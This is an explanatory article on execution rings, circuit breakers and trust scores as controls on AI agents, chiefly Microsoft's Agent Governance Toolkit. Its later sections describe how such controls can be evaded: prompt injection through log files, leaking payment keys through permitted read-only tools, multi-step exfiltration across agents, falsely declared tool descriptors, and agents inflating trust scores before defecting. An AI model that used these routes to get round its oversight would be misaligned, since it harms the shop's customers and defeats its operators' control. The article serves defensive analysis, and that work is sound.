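# Execution rings and circuit breakers for AI agents

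## What execution rings and circuit breakers are and where they come from

Execution rings and circuit breakers are two kinds of control on AI agents. An agent here is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools such as file edits, database queries or emails. An execution ring is a privilege level that determines which actions an agent may take. A system has a few numbered rings, and lower numbers mean more privilege. A circuit breaker automatically blocks further calls once a measured signal, such as the share of calls that fail, passes a threshold.

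Protection rings date from the time-sharing computers of the 1960s, and software circuit breakers from the web services of the 2000s. Engineers have since adapted both to AI agents, most fully in Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit of 2026. The agent versions differ from the originals more than their shared names suggest.

### Where software can refuse an agent's action

An agent runs in a loop. A host program, which is ordinary software around the model, sends the model its task and a description of the available tools. The model returns text. If that text is a tool call, which gives a tool's name and arguments, the host program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input for the next round. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer or the host program stops it.

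An operations agent at an online shop might have tools for reading server logs, editing configuration files, emailing customers and deleting old backups. If the checkout page slows down one night, the agent might read the logs, find a disk that is nearly full, and propose deleting every backup older than thirty days. The model has only produced a line of text so far, and the backups are deleted only if the host program passes the call on to the backup system. A check between the model's output and the deletion can refuse the call, and the model then gets an error message instead of a result. The place in the software where such a check sits is called an enforcement point.

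A mistake can do more harm with some of these tools than with others. Reading a log changes nothing. A bad configuration edit may take the shop offline, but someone can restore the old file. Nobody can recall an email from a customer's inbox, and a deleted backup is gone unless a second copy exists.

Microsoft argues that instructions to a model, such as never to delete a backup without permission, are useful but unenforceable, because they share one stream of text with user input, retrieved documents and possibly an attacker's words. It makes this argument in introducing the Agent Control Specification, a newer module of its toolkit. An attacker could easily reach the shop's agent through its logs, since anyone who types in the search box may be writing to a file that the agent will later read. A check in the host program examines the proposed call itself, and an attacker's text cannot override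 its rules.

The module supports checks at eight points, from the agent's startup to its shutdown. For rings, the most important check comes just before a tool call, because that is the last chance to block the action. A check after the call can keep the tool's output from the model, but it cannot undo an action such as sending an email.

### Protection rings in Multics

Multics was a time-sharing system that MIT developed with Honeywell and, until 1969, with Bell Telephone Laboratories. Its users had different goals and answered to different authorities, so they needed protection from one another, but much of the value of sharing a machine came from building on other people's programs. Many computers of the period had two modes, one for the supervisor (the core of the operating system) and one for everything else. The Multics designers generalised these into eight rings.

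*A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings* (Schroeder and Saltzer, 1972) described a processor that would enforce the rings almost entirely in hardware. A process, which is a running program acting for one user, has r rings numbered from 0 to r − 1. Each ring's permissions are a subset of those of every lower-numbered ring, so ring 0 has the most privilege and ring r − 1 the least.

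Multics divided memory into segments, each containing a program or data. Every segment had a descriptor with three flags, for reading, writing and executing, and three ring numbers, R1 ≤ R2 ≤ R3. Where the flags allowed it, a process could write to the segment from rings 0 to R1, read it from rings 0 to R2, and execute it directly from rings R1 to R2. A process in rings R2 + 1 to R3 could enter the segment only at designated entry points, called gates.

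Suppose a payroll program has the numbers 1, 1 and 5. A process running in ring 4 cannot read the program's code or jump into the middle of it, but it can call a gate. The processor then switches the process to ring 1 while the payroll code runs, and switches it back to ring 4 when the code returns. The same process could not call the program at all from ring 6.

The processor made these comparisons at every reference to memory, so no machine-language program could bypass them. They added little work because the processor already had to read the descriptor to locate the segment.

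A privileged procedure often works on arguments from a less privileged caller, who may try to trick it into reading or altering something the caller could not touch. The hardware guarded against this by tracking the highest-numbered ring that could have influenced an address and checking the access as though the process were running in that ring. A hostile sentence in a log file can trick a privileged agent in the same way, by steering it into acting for an outsider. Yet the ring check in Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026), the toolkit's specification for rings, compares only the agent's ring with the ring that the action requires, and neither depends directly on what the agent has just read. The newer Agent Control Specification is closer to the old hardware because the host program can pass along the sensitivity of everything the agent has handled so far, and a policy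 can take it into account.

Schroeder and Saltzer presented rings as a compromise. In a fully general scheme, each part of a computation could have its own set of permissions, with no fixed relation to the others, but they considered it "a difficult research problem" to make such a scheme economical and simple. Nesting the permissions made rings easy to build but limits what they can express. At the online shop, rings alone cannot let one agent send emails but not delete backups while another does the reverse, because one agent's permissions would always have to contain the other's. The shop needs rules about individual tools for that.

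### Four rings on x86, and why two went unused

Intel brought rings to the personal computer with its 80286 processor of 1982, which had four privilege levels, numbered 0 to 3. Later x86 processors kept them. The processor stores the current level in two bits of a register. Some instructions, such as those that halt the machine or load the tables that map memory, work only at level 0. At any other level they cause a fault that passes control to the operating system. As in Multics, code in an outer ring can enter an inner one only at entry points that the operating system has set up.

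Most operating systems nevertheless used only ring 0, for the kernel, and ring 3, for applications. One reason was that many other processors had only a kernel mode and a user mode, and the developers of Unix and Windows wanted code that would run on several kinds of machine. The other was how x86 protects memory. From the 80386 onward, operating systems relied mainly on paging, and each page has a single privilege bit, which separates ring 3 from rings 0, 1 and 2. A device driver in ring 1 could still overwrite the kernel's pages, so moving it there gained little. Exceptions included IBM's OS/2, which ran some input and output code in ring 2, and early versions of the Xen hypervisor, which put guest operating systems in ring 1.

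The history gives little reason to think four rings are too many for agents, because neither page tables nor portability constrains a check on tool calls. A more serious difference is how an agent gets its ring. In Multics, a process changed rings as control passed from one procedure to another, and each segment's access list set the ring numbers. Programs on Multics and x86 did not gain access to ring 0 through good behaviour. In the toolkit, the ring belongs to the agent and comes from a trust score, a number that summarises the agent's record and identity checks.

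Execution rings for AI agents still follow the principle of least privilege, the rule that a program or agent should have only the permissions its task requires. Under Microsoft's specification, an unknown agent therefore starts in ring 3, the most restricted ring.

### The software circuit breaker

Michael Nygard popularised the software circuit breaker in *Release It!*, a 2007 book about keeping large systems running. *Circuit Breaker* (2014), on Martin Fowler's website, briefly explains the pattern with sample code. The pattern addresses a problem with network calls, which can fail outright or, worse, hang until they time out.

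Suppose the shop's checkout relies on an outside payment service, and the service stops responding. Each customer's request occupies memory and a thread (one of a limited number of slots for work in progress) while it waits. Soon the checkout server has no slots left. Pages that don't need the payment service stop loading, and other systems that depend on the checkout server begin to hang too, in what engineers call a cascading failure.

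A circuit breaker is a wrapper around the risky call. It has three states, with names from electrical wiring, where current flows through a closed circuit:

- **Closed.** Calls pass through to the service, and the breaker counts failures. When the count reaches a threshold, the breaker trips, which means that it changes to open.
- **Open.** Every call returns an error at once, without reaching the service.
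- **Half-open.** After a waiting period the breaker lets a trial call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes again; if it fails, the wait starts over.

A household breaker stays off until somebody resets it by hand, but a software breaker can test the connection itself. The 2014 article recommends that operations staff also be able to trip and reset it. The waiting period spaces out the tests and, according to Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern*, an older guide for developers, gives the system time to correct whatever caused the failure. Blocking calls also reduces the load on a service that may be struggling to recover.

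The caller still has to handle the error. A shop might queue a card payment for later, or show stock figures that are a few minutes old. This design assumes that the caller is working properly and the service is faulty, and the breaker exists mainly to keep the fault from spreading to the caller.

### Isolating the caller

Breakers for agents often reverse that arrangement. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on a Microsoft engineering blog, describes the toolkit's version, which measures what share of an agent's actions comply with policy. When the share falls below 99 per cent, the system restricts that agent's capabilities until the share recovers, even if the services the agent uses are working normally. If the shop's operations agent starts proposing edits to files outside its remit, the agent loses access, while the mail server and the backup store go on serving everyone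 else.

The older sense of "circuit breaker" is still used alongside the new one. Microsoft's April 2026 announcement, *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, lists circuit breakers as the remedy for cascading failures, the problem Nygard addressed. For rogue agents, it lists ring isolation, trust scores that decay, and an automated kill switch.

A circuit breaker that monitors an agent instead of a service needs a different definition of failure. A timeout is unambiguous, but what counts as a policy violation depends on how well someone wrote the policy, and an agent that deletes the wrong backup without breaking a rule produces no error at all. Pausing is also less likely to help. An overloaded service may recover during a pause because its load has fallen, but an agent with a bad instruction in its context, or a model prone to a certain mistake, will probably be no better afterward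 unless someone has changed something.

Circuit breakers often appear alongside rate limits and kill switches. A rate limit caps how many calls an agent may make per unit of time, whether or not the calls succeed. A kill switch terminates one agent or all agents. "Circuit breaker" is also the name of an unrelated technique that alters a model's internal representations to interrupt harmful output.

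### The Microsoft toolkit

Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit on 2 April 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify the code. Its developers openly borrowed privilege rings from operating systems and circuit breakers from site reliability engineering, the practice of running large services to meet numerical reliability targets.

The first release had seven packages. Agent Runtime contained the execution rings and the kill switch, and Agent SRE contained the circuit breakers and error budgets (the share of failures that a reliability target allows over a period). Agent OS checks each action against policy before execution, and Agent Mesh handles identity and computes trust scores from 0 to 1000. The remaining three packages cover regulatory compliance, plugins and reinforcement learning training for agents. Teams can install the packages separately, so a company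 may well run the breakers without the rings, or the rings without the breakers.

The contents have changed a lot since. Within a week Microsoft was describing nine packages, including a new one for the rings, which is documented in Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor*. Version 4.0.0, released on 1 June 2026, merged 45 Python packages into five. Version 4.1.0 followed on 9 June and is the latest version mentioned in Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an undated outside assessment. Rubinlake found that the software was still in public preview, meaning that Microsoft reserves the right to make breaking changes. It cited no production deployments, and noted that one maintainer did much of the work and that a promised move to an independent foundation had not happened.

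The preview label matters most for the rings. Microsoft wrote in the notes for version 3.6.0, dated 12 May 2026, that the rings had been "stubs" (placeholders without working code) and now enforced real boundaries. But mosiddi's article of 9 April had already described, in the present tense, how the system blocks a ring 2 agent that attempts a ring 1 operation. The documentation from the toolkit's first weeks is therefore poor evidence of what the software did at the time.

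Microsoft published formal specifications with the same release. The one for rings, dated 17 May, is a draft. Some of its provisions are binding on every implementation, and others are defaults, including the number of calls per second that each ring allows. According to the specification, the reference code can record a quarantine, the temporary isolation of one agent, but does not enforce it. The toolkit's documents are also inconsistent in places, including on the trust score an agent needs for a given ring.

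Similar controls have reached Microsoft's commercial products. *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* (Bishop, 2026) reported on 19 October 2026 that new features in Microsoft 365 E7 and Project Perception will assess each agent's risk and can block an agent from making changes, require a person to step in, or shut the agent down.

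## What each ring lets an agent do

In the Microsoft toolkit, an agent's ring, which is normally determined by its trust score, controls which computing resources the agent can use directly, such as the network and the file system. It also controls which actions the agent may take, because every action has a required ring, which the toolkit compares with the agent's ring.

### Limits on resources

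Microsoft gives the four rings these default limits:

| Ring | Intended for | Network | Files | Subprocesses | Tools running at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, Root | Configuring the governance system | Yes | All | Yes | 32 |
| 1, Privileged | Irreversible actions | Yes | All | Yes | 16 |
| 2, Standard | Reversible actions | Listed destinations | Own directories and granted paths | Yes | 8 |
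| 3, Sandbox | Reading and research | No | None | No | 2 |

The largest step is from ring 3 to ring 2, where an agent gains some access to the network, files and subprocesses. A subprocess is another program that the agent's program starts, such as a shell command. Rings 0 and 1 differ only in how many tools can run at the same time. No agent can take a ring 0 action through the toolkit's standard interface, so in practice agents have three rings. If the software cannot find an agent's ring in the table, it applies the limits for ring 3.

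Teams can change these values, including the list of network destinations for ring 2. An empty list permits every destination, so a team that never fills it in gives ring 2 the same network access as ring 1.

### The ring that an action requires

Whoever registers an action with the toolkit fills in a descriptor, a short record of what the action does. The descriptor has a field for whether the action is administrative, another for whether it only reads data, and a third for its reversibility, which is full, partial or none. It can also contain the address of a call that undoes the action, and a period of up to a day in which undoing is possible. The toolkit works through four rules in order and stops at the first that applies:

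1. An administrative action requires ring 0.
2. An action that changes something and has no reversibility requires ring 1.
3. A read-only action requires ring 3.
4. Any other action requires ring 2.

The last rule puts every write that someone can at least partly undo in ring 2. The specification also assigns default risk weights of 0.2 to fully reversible actions, 0.65 to partly reversible ones and 0.95 to irreversible ones. By these weights, a partly reversible write is closer to an irreversible one than to a fully reversible one, but the four rules don't use the weights or the undo period.

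For the online shop's operations agent, the rules give these results:

| Action | Likely description | Required ring |
|---|---|---|
| Read the server logs | Read-only | 3 |
| Edit a configuration file | Write, reversible if the tool keeps the old version | 2 |
| Draft an email to a customer | Write, reversible | 2 |
| Send the email | Write, irreversible | 1 |
| Delete old backups | Write, irreversible unless a second copy exists | 1 |
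| Change the agent's own ring limits | Administrative | 0 |

On the night the checkout page slows down, an agent in ring 2 could therefore read the logs, find the full disk and change a setting. It could draft an apology to customers but not send it, and the toolkit would reject its proposal to delete the backups.

### The order of checks

The enforcement point first checks which ring the action requires. If the action requires ring 0, the enforcement point refuses it regardless of the agent's ring and replies that a human site reliability engineer must vouch for the operation through a separate channel. For any other action, it grants access unless the agent's ring number is higher than the required one.

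The check allows an agent in ring *a* to take an action that requires ring *q* only if *q* is not 0 and *a* ≤ *q*. A ring 2 agent can read logs, which requires ring 3, but cannot delete backups, which requires ring 1. The check's reply includes both ring numbers and a readable reason. An error in the check itself also counts as a refusal.

A separate check covers resources. When an agent tries to use the network, the file system or a subprocess, the check looks up the agent's row in the first table. This check always allows tool execution, the fourth type of resource.

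Microsoft's *Tutorial 06 — Execution Sandboxing* sketches a longer sequence, with a rate limit before the ring check and a list of permitted tools after it. Unlike the specification, it treats an agent's attempt to act one ring above its own as a warning, and a comment in the sample code recommends logging the attempt and allowing it, since the agent "might be testing boundaries". Because ring 1 is one ring above ring 2, a developer who followed the comment would let the ring 2 agent delete the backups, which the specification forbids.

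### Secrets, emails and declared reversibility

The shop's configuration files probably contain the key that lets its software charge customers' cards. Reading that key requires only ring 3, the same as reading a help page, because the required ring depends only on whether an action changes anything. Multics could deny the outer rings access to a sensitive segment of memory, but the toolkit's rules classify an action without regard to what it reads.

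A leak is at least as hard to reverse as a deletion. Although the shop can replace a stolen key, it has no way to take back its customers' addresses once an outsider has seen them. But marking a read as irreversible has no effect, because the second rule exempts read-only actions. Marking it as administrative moves it to ring 0, where no agent can use it. The tutorial shows a manual override that sets the ring for a particular action. A careful team could use it to move reads of secrets to ring 2 or ring 1, but someone would have to think to do this for each one.

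Sending a routine order confirmation email requires ring 1, as does deleting every backup. A configuration change that cuts every price to a penny requires only ring 2 because the old file is easy to restore, even though orders placed in the meantime are harder to cancel. The rules are based on whether someone can restore the data. That is a reasonable first guess at how much harm an action might do, but it leaves out how many people the action affects and what happens before anyone reverses it.

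The classification also depends on an accurate descriptor. The specification's validation rules cover the format of names and addresses and the length of the undo period. They do not require an action marked fully reversible to have an undo call, or require that the call work. Even honest authors may classify similar actions differently. The tutorial classifies a deployment to Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines, as irreversible. Its later example of a deployment to a staging environment (a rehearsal copy of the real service) has a rollback call. Both choices are defensible, but they put similar operations in different rings.

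If the shop installs a tool from an outside developer, an attacker may have written its descriptor. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) treats a tool's description as untrusted and looks for evidence of what the tool does. The system records the tool's calls to the operating system, runs it in a mock environment to observe its effects, and can analyse its source code. The paper reports tests on eight harmless tools and eight malicious variants that kept the original descriptions.

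The system classified 88 per cent of the 16 tools correctly using descriptions, system calls and observed effects. Its reported scores imply that it caught six of the eight malicious tools and refused no harmless ones. Source code analysis exposed more risky behaviour but also led the system to block more harmless tools. The sample is small, but the method would suit the toolkit's read-only field, since it would catch a tool that is declared read-only but writes a file. Reversibility would be harder to test because a tester would also have to run the undo call and compare the state of the environment before and after.

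### Research without a network

Microsoft describes ring 3 as suitable for reading and research, yet a program in ring 3 cannot open a web page or a log file by itself. It has to use tools, which the resource check always allows. The tutorial's sample list of tools for ring 3 contains a web search and a file reader. The documents fit together only if those tools run outside the agent's sandbox, with access that the agent lacks. (Another rule always allows an agent to use its own session directory, and Microsoft does not state which rule prevails in ring 3.)

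What a ring 3 agent can reach depends on how its tools are built. A log reader could return the payment key if it accepts any file path instead of opening only the log directory. A web search sends text to an outside server, so a hostile log entry could get the agent to put the key into a search query. Both the file read and the search would count as read-only actions. The lowest ring stops an agent from altering the shop's data, but not from leaking it through those two tools.

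### Permitted actions that do harm together

Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* documents a similar gap. If the policy permits an agent to read a database and send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, the agent could read the customer list and post it to a public channel. The toolkit would allow both steps because it does not connect one permitted action with the next. In another example, an agent finds a confidential personnel document with a permitted search and summarises it in a permitted message.

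Adjusting the rings would not fix this. The ring check receives two numbers, the agent's ring and the action's required ring. Both are the same whether the agent has just read the customer list or the shop's opening hours, so the check must allow the message in both cases or refuse it in both. Because the rings are nested, the shop also cannot use them to create an agent that can post but not read.

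*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines a policy as a function of the agent's identity, its steps so far, its proposed action and the state of the organisation. The function returns a probability that the action breaks a rule. Ordinary access control is the special case that ignores the earlier steps. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but its argument does not depend on any. It adds that human approval does not automatically solve the problem, since approving one action does not settle whether the steps before it already contained a violation.

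Microsoft suggests several partial remedies, including blocking messages that match patterns for personal data, restricting where an agent can send data, and capping the number of tool calls. Pattern matching may catch a column of email addresses but miss the same customers described in a paragraph. A cap does little to prevent a leak that takes two calls. Restricting destinations looks more useful, though it fails if the public channel is on a chat service that the agent legitimately uses. Microsoft says it is also building policies that evaluate sequences of actions.

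Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, measured how much a check on single actions can miss in coding harnesses, the host programs that connect a language model to a shell, files and the network so that it can write software. They wrote 12 five-step attacks and tested them against an idealised policy that permitted only the tools, programs, folders and websites that the legitimate work required. The policy judged each step on its own and missed four of the attacks.

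Only two of those four attacks depended on the order of events. In one, instructions hidden in a bug report led the agent to run a permitted shell program. In the other, one agent wrote an encoded secret to a shared file, and a second agent read the file and sent its contents to a permitted website. The other two hid something dangerous inside a single file, such as an archive built to unpack outside its folder. A check on single actions could have caught those by inspecting the file.

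A crude remedy is to refuse nearly all further changes and outside communication once an agent has read anything untrusted or sensitive. This stopped all 12 attacks in the same test, but it also blocked 10 of 12 harmless workflows, because most coding jobs begin with a bug report that someone else wrote. Hegelich and colleagues instead label each session and file by how trustworthy the content's origin is and whether the content is sensitive. An agent that has read and summarised an outside bug report can still edit code and run tests without network access. An agent that has read a secret cannot send anything over the network until the system removes the secret or an operator grants a waiver. The labels stay attached to files, so the second agent in the secret-copying attack inherits the restriction.

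This version stopped all 12 attacks and let all 12 harmless workflows finish. The same team designed the attacks and the defence, and with so few cases the 95 per cent confidence interval for the blocking rate extends down to 74 per cent. The result is still good evidence that keeping a brief record of earlier steps can stop such attacks without blocking ordinary work. At the shop, the same method would refuse the chat message if the agent had read the customer list but allow it if the agent had read only the opening hours, provided someone had labelled the customer list as sensitive.

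Ravindran and Deochake found much the same in 20 single-action and multi-action scenarios. Their full policies produced the right decision in every scenario, but performance fell substantially when they removed the rules about combinations and about whether a tool's behaviour matched its declaration. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes another approach, which merges the policies of all the tools in a session into one set of controls at the start.

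### Rings that follow an agent's role

Hegelich and colleagues also use four rings, which they call Trust and Authority Rings. The numbering resembles Microsoft's, but the contents are different:

| Ring | Microsoft toolkit | Hegelich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Administrative actions, closed to agents | The monitor that checks every tool call |
| 1 | Agents that may take irreversible actions | Tools that help the human operator judge a request |
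| 2 | Agents that may make reversible changes | Coordinating agents, reviewers and agents with special grants |
| 3 | Agents that may only read | Workers, offline by default and confined to a workspace |

An agent's ring here depends on its job, not on a trust score. A worker does not move to ring 2 by behaving well. Ring 0 is fixed code that no agent can rewrite, so it is more like the Multics supervisor than a level an agent might hold. It checks a command even after ring 1 has decoded it and shown it to a person. The monitor is in ring 0 and the operator is in ring 1, which leaves only two rings for agents.

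Signed tokens provide the finer distinctions. A token lists the tools, folders, programs and network addresses that an agent may use, along with an expiry time and a quota of calls. An agent that delegates work can pass on some or all of its permissions but cannot add any. One ring 2 agent might hold a token for security tests on a single laboratory network while another holds a token for reviewing code, and neither token has to include all of the other's permissions.

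The sequence of checks is therefore longer than Microsoft's. Ring 0 verifies the agent's token and confirms that the tool's code has not changed since registration. It then checks whether the session's labels rule out this class of action, and whether the action would complete a forbidden combination. Specialised guards inspect files, network addresses, passwords and the like. If every check passes, the tool runs with limited resources, and ring 0 examines the output for secrets before recording the result.

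In a test on single calls, ring 0 blocked 124 of 132 attacks before the team added rules for the kinds it had missed, and it refused none of 120 harmless calls. These results are evidence that the guards work, but they provide little evidence on whether ranking agents is worthwhile, because the experiments did not vary the number of rings or include a setup without them.

### Rings or a list of tools

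An alternative to rings is to list the tools that each agent may use. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) describes AgentWarden, a system that makes such a list for each task. A session for summarising documents, for example, has four tools: one for reading files, one for fetching web pages and two for consulting the agent's memory. AgentWarden tells the agent only about those four and intercepts every call, so the agent cannot use another tool even if it works out that one exists. The list has no levels, and permission to use one tool does not imply permission to use any other.

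Rings control permissions less precisely than a list of allowed tools. Each of the shop agent's four original tools can be on or off a list, which gives 2⁴, or 16, possible sets of permissions. Rings offer only three of these: reading alone, reading and editing, or all four tools. They cannot let an agent read logs and email customers without also giving it access to the configuration and the backups. With ten tools, there are 1,024 possible sets but still at most three rings for agents.

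Lists of tools don't detect harmful combinations either, since an agent with both the database and the chat service on its list can still leak the customer records. With lists, the shop can give those tools to different agents, which it can't do with rings. But two agents can still leak data together, as the attack through a shared file shows.

Microsoft's *ADR 0002* (2026), which records the decision to use rings, accepts the loss of precision. Microsoft considered the alternative of role-based access control, in which an administrator defines roles and gives each one permissions. It preferred a small, predictable scale based on how much damage an action could do, and wanted to avoid creating a separate role for every kind of agent. It left detailed authorisation to other controls, including lists of tools and human approval.

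The simplicity has practical value. A new tool gets its required ring from its descriptor, so nobody has to revise every agent's permissions. If an agent in ring 2 misbehaves, moving it to ring 3 removes all its write actions at once, including any an administrator might have forgotten. Comparing two numbers is also easy to explain to an auditor. For a company with hundreds of agents and a changing collection of tools, these benefits may well matter more than the missing combinations.

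Microsoft's example uses rings and lists together. For ring 1, it denies only the tool that drops a database and permits everything else, so a tool with a different name that empties the same database would be allowed. A list of permitted tools is safer because new tools are blocked until someone adds them.

Adding a list recovers only some of the precision lost by using rings. If the shop wants an agent that sends order confirmations but cannot delete backups, it can put the agent in ring 1 and list only the email tool. But the agent then also gets ring 1's resource limits, which allow access to the whole file system and an unrestricted network. Alternatively, the shop can override the email tool's classification and move it to ring 2. This keeps the agent's resources narrower but makes the tool available to every other ring 2 agent whose list does not exclude it.

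## How an agent's trust score is computed

An agent's ring normally depends on its trust score, so anything that raises the score can widen the agent's permissions. Microsoft has published several inconsistent ways of calculating the score. The most detailed is in its *Trust Score Calibration Guide*, a manual for teams that run agents.

### Four weighted parts

The guide's trust score T is a weighted average of four parts, each of which runs from 0 to 1000, like the score itself:

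T = 0.35C + 0.25S + 0.25B + 0.15I

C, for compliance, reflects the share of the agent's actions that pass policy checks, counted over its last 1,000 actions or the last seven days, whichever is larger. S reflects how many of its tasks succeed. B, for behaviour, is 1000 until monitoring software flags something unusual, such as a burst of calls. I, for identity, depends on whether the agent has a registered identifier, valid credentials and a verified sponsor, who is the person responsible for it.

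Microsoft gives the example of an agent whose parts are 900, 700, 650 and 800. The formula yields

0.35 × 900 + 0.25 × 700 + 0.25 × 650 + 0.15 × 800 = 315 + 175 + 162.5 + 120 = 772.5

but the guide prints a total of 750. A plain average would be 762.5, so a missing set of weights doesn't explain the difference. Most likely someone typed in a round number as an illustration. Both totals fall in the band from 700 to 899, which Microsoft calls "trusted". The bands above and below it are "verified partner", from 900, and "standard", from 500 to 699. "Probationary" covers 300 to 499, and anything lower is "untrusted".

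The guide states its penalties as deductions from one part, so the effect on the total depends on that part's weight:

| Event | Deduction from the part | Loss in total score |
|---|---|---|
| Policy violation | 50 from compliance | 17.5 |
| Failed task | 100 from task success | 25 |
| Anomaly | 200 from behaviour | 50 |
| Anomaly that triggers quarantine | 500 from behaviour | 125 |
| Expired credentials | 200 from identity | 30 |
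| Unverified sponsor | 100 from identity | 15 |

By this arithmetic, breaking a rule lowers an agent's score less than failing at a task. The online shop's operations agent loses 17.5 points for trying to open a forbidden file and 25 for failing to free up disk space. (Failures in production count three times as much as others.) The gap may be smaller in practice, because a violation also slightly lowers the share of compliant actions and might register as an anomaly. Microsoft also describes violations as "hard penalties" with immediate effect, which could mean that the 50 points come straight off the total.

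A weighted average also lets a high score in one part offset a low score in another. Twenty violations would reduce the compliance part to zero, but if the other three parts stayed at 1000, the total would still be 650, which is more than a newly registered agent gets.

### Starting, rising and decaying

Microsoft bases a new agent's starting score on its origin. An agent with a registered identifier and a verified sponsor starts at 600, and one with an identifier but no sponsor starts at 450. An agent migrated from an older system starts at 500. An unregistered agent that administrators find already running starts at 200. A sub-agent starts with 70 per cent of the score of the agent that created it.

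These starting values seem inconsistent with the formula, since a newcomer that has never failed or broken a rule should have full marks for both. Presumably its score stays near the starting value at first because scores can rise by at most 50 points a day. At that rate, an agent can go from 600 to 900 in six days, but it needs at least seven days of observation before promotion to a higher band. Even if the seven-day wait begins again at each band, an agent could become a verified partner in two weeks, although Microsoft reserves that band for agents with a "long track record".

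Scores also decay when an agent is idle for more than a week. The guide's formula for the daily loss is 2 × (days idle − 7), but the text below it gives a steady two points a day, with a maximum loss of 46 by day 30. The two agree only if the formula gives the total loss so far, because as a daily loss it would add up to 552 points by day 30. To keep scheduled downtime from locking an agent out, decay cannot take a verified partner below 700 or a trusted agent below 500.

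### Five parts in the specifications and the code

Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), a draft specification, divides the score differently. It gives policy compliance and security posture a weight of 0.25 each, output quality 0.20, and resource efficiency and collaboration with other agents 0.15 each. It does not include identity as a component. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026) repeats these weights and adds that every new agent starts at 500, whatever its origin.

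Each part in this version is a moving average on a scale from 0 to 100. After each event, the software adds nine tenths of the old value to a tenth of the new signal, which is 100 for a good event and 0 for a bad one. An event's influence falls by more than half after seven later signals, and to about 1 per cent of its initial level after 44.

The published code is closer to the specifications than to the guide. Microsoft's *agentmesh 3.7.0*, the toolkit's Rust package, has the five parts but takes an unweighted average of those that have received at least one signal. According to Microsoft's tutorial *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*, the Python package uses the five parts with the specified weights, which a team can change.

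The difference in the Rust code greatly affects new agents' scores. If the host program reports only policy checks, only compliance counts, and the score after n clean checks is 1000 − 500 × 0.9ⁿ. Five checks give 705, enough for the trusted band, and sixteen give 907, enough for a verified partner. The Rust scorer has no daily cap or observation period, so an agent could become a verified partner within seconds of starting work. A violation at that point would cut the score to 817, and six more clean checks would bring it back above 900.

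The Rust package also contains a simpler scorer. In Microsoft's *agentmesh 3.2.2*, it adds 10 points for a success, subtracts 50 for a failure, and multiplies the score by 0.95 for every hour without an update. The feature list of Microsoft's *agentmesh 4.0.0*, released in July 2026, still includes this scorer. The description of the Python package, Microsoft's *agentmesh platform*, shows another scheme, in which one compliant and successful task raises a score from 820 to 838.

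The methods diverge most when an agent is idle. The last column below shows what happens to a score of 800 over a weekend of 60 hours without activity:

| Method | Usual starting score | How the score changes | 800 after the weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration guide | 450 or 600 | Four weighted parts | 800 |
| Identity specification | 500 | Five weighted parts | 680 |
| Rust, five-part scorer | 500 | Plain average of the parts with signals | 800 |
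| Rust, simple scorer | 500 | +10 or −50 per event | 37 |

Under the simple scorer, the shop's agent would be trusted at the end of Friday and untrusted by Monday. An agent new to the software would have a score of 500, and even a perfect score falls below that after 14 idle hours. A team can change the decay rate, but it first has to know which scorer it is running. The guide is a poor basis for predicting an agent's actual score.

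### What a good record is evidence of

If an agent has performed the same kind of action n times without a failure, and each attempt is independent, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. For 1,000 actions without a failure, that is 0.3 per cent.

An agent's actions are seldom all of the same kind. If 990 of the 1,000 were log reads and ten were emails to customers, the record is consistent with a failure rate for emails of up to 26 per cent. It provides no direct evidence about deleting backups, which the agent has never done. The score combines all the actions into one number, and the ring assigned from that score also covers actions the agent has never tried.

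The tutorial's sample code makes this worse. It records every successful tool call as a completed task, so an agent could raise its score by reading logs. Each success also counts as a good signal for policy compliance, though finishing a task is weak evidence of following rules, especially if the agent was never likely to break one. A failure counts only against output quality. Microsoft defends this difference on the ground that an agent may follow every rule and still fail.

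An action counted as a success may not have worked. Microsoft acknowledges that the toolkit's logs record what an agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, without verifying the effect. If an outside service returns out-of-date data with a normal success code, the log shows an action that was allowed and executed. The toolkit also allows everything by default if a developer forgets to load any policies. An agent would then presumably have perfect compliance, because it had no policies to violate.

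An agent's trust score can also reflect the behaviour of a model it no longer uses. An agent's behaviour depends heavily on its model, and companies replace models every few months. The identity record in Microsoft's specification has fields for the agent's name, cryptographic key, sponsor and capabilities, but none for the model or its version. If the shop moved its operations agent to a new model, the agent would keep the same identifier and score.

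Developers have argued over whether an agent should keep its reputation when its model changes, in an online discussion of *ERC-8259*, a draft proposal for a registry of AI agents' identities and reputations. One participant suggested that each new model start its reputation from scratch. Another agreed that inherited reputation becomes dangerous once an upgrade can change how an agent reasons, and proposed separating identities tied to fixed model weights from those that may evolve. Resetting the score at every upgrade would be safer, but even a minor update would discard months of evidence. Keeping part of the score and requiring new tests before any high-risk action seems like a sensible compromise.

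Even if the model stays the same, an agent's record reflects only how it behaved on past inputs. Suppose the shop's agent has a score of 950 when it opens a log containing an attacker's instructions. Its score is still 950 when it proposes its next action, because the score changes only after a recorded event. Microsoft states that the toolkit does not detect this kind of corruption of an agent's reasoning. If the attacker asks only for permitted actions, the toolkit may never record a violation, and the completed steps could even raise the score.

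### Building trust and then defecting

Online marketplaces have dealt with attacks on reputation for decades. A seller might deliver a hundred cheap items, collect good reviews, and then take payment for an expensive item that never arrives. An agent can similarly do harmless work until its score is high enough for the ring it needs to take a damaging action. An attacker can also skip this wait by taking over an agent that already has a high score.

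The guide's daily cap and observation period slow this attack down but do little else, since an automated agent can easily do two weeks of routine work. The penalties come after the damage, and they deter only someone who wants to keep using the same agent, not an attacker who needs a single transfer of the customer database. Preventing this takes a limit on what one action can do whatever the agent's score, such as the hard gates that the next section compares with scores.

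### Alternating good and bad conduct

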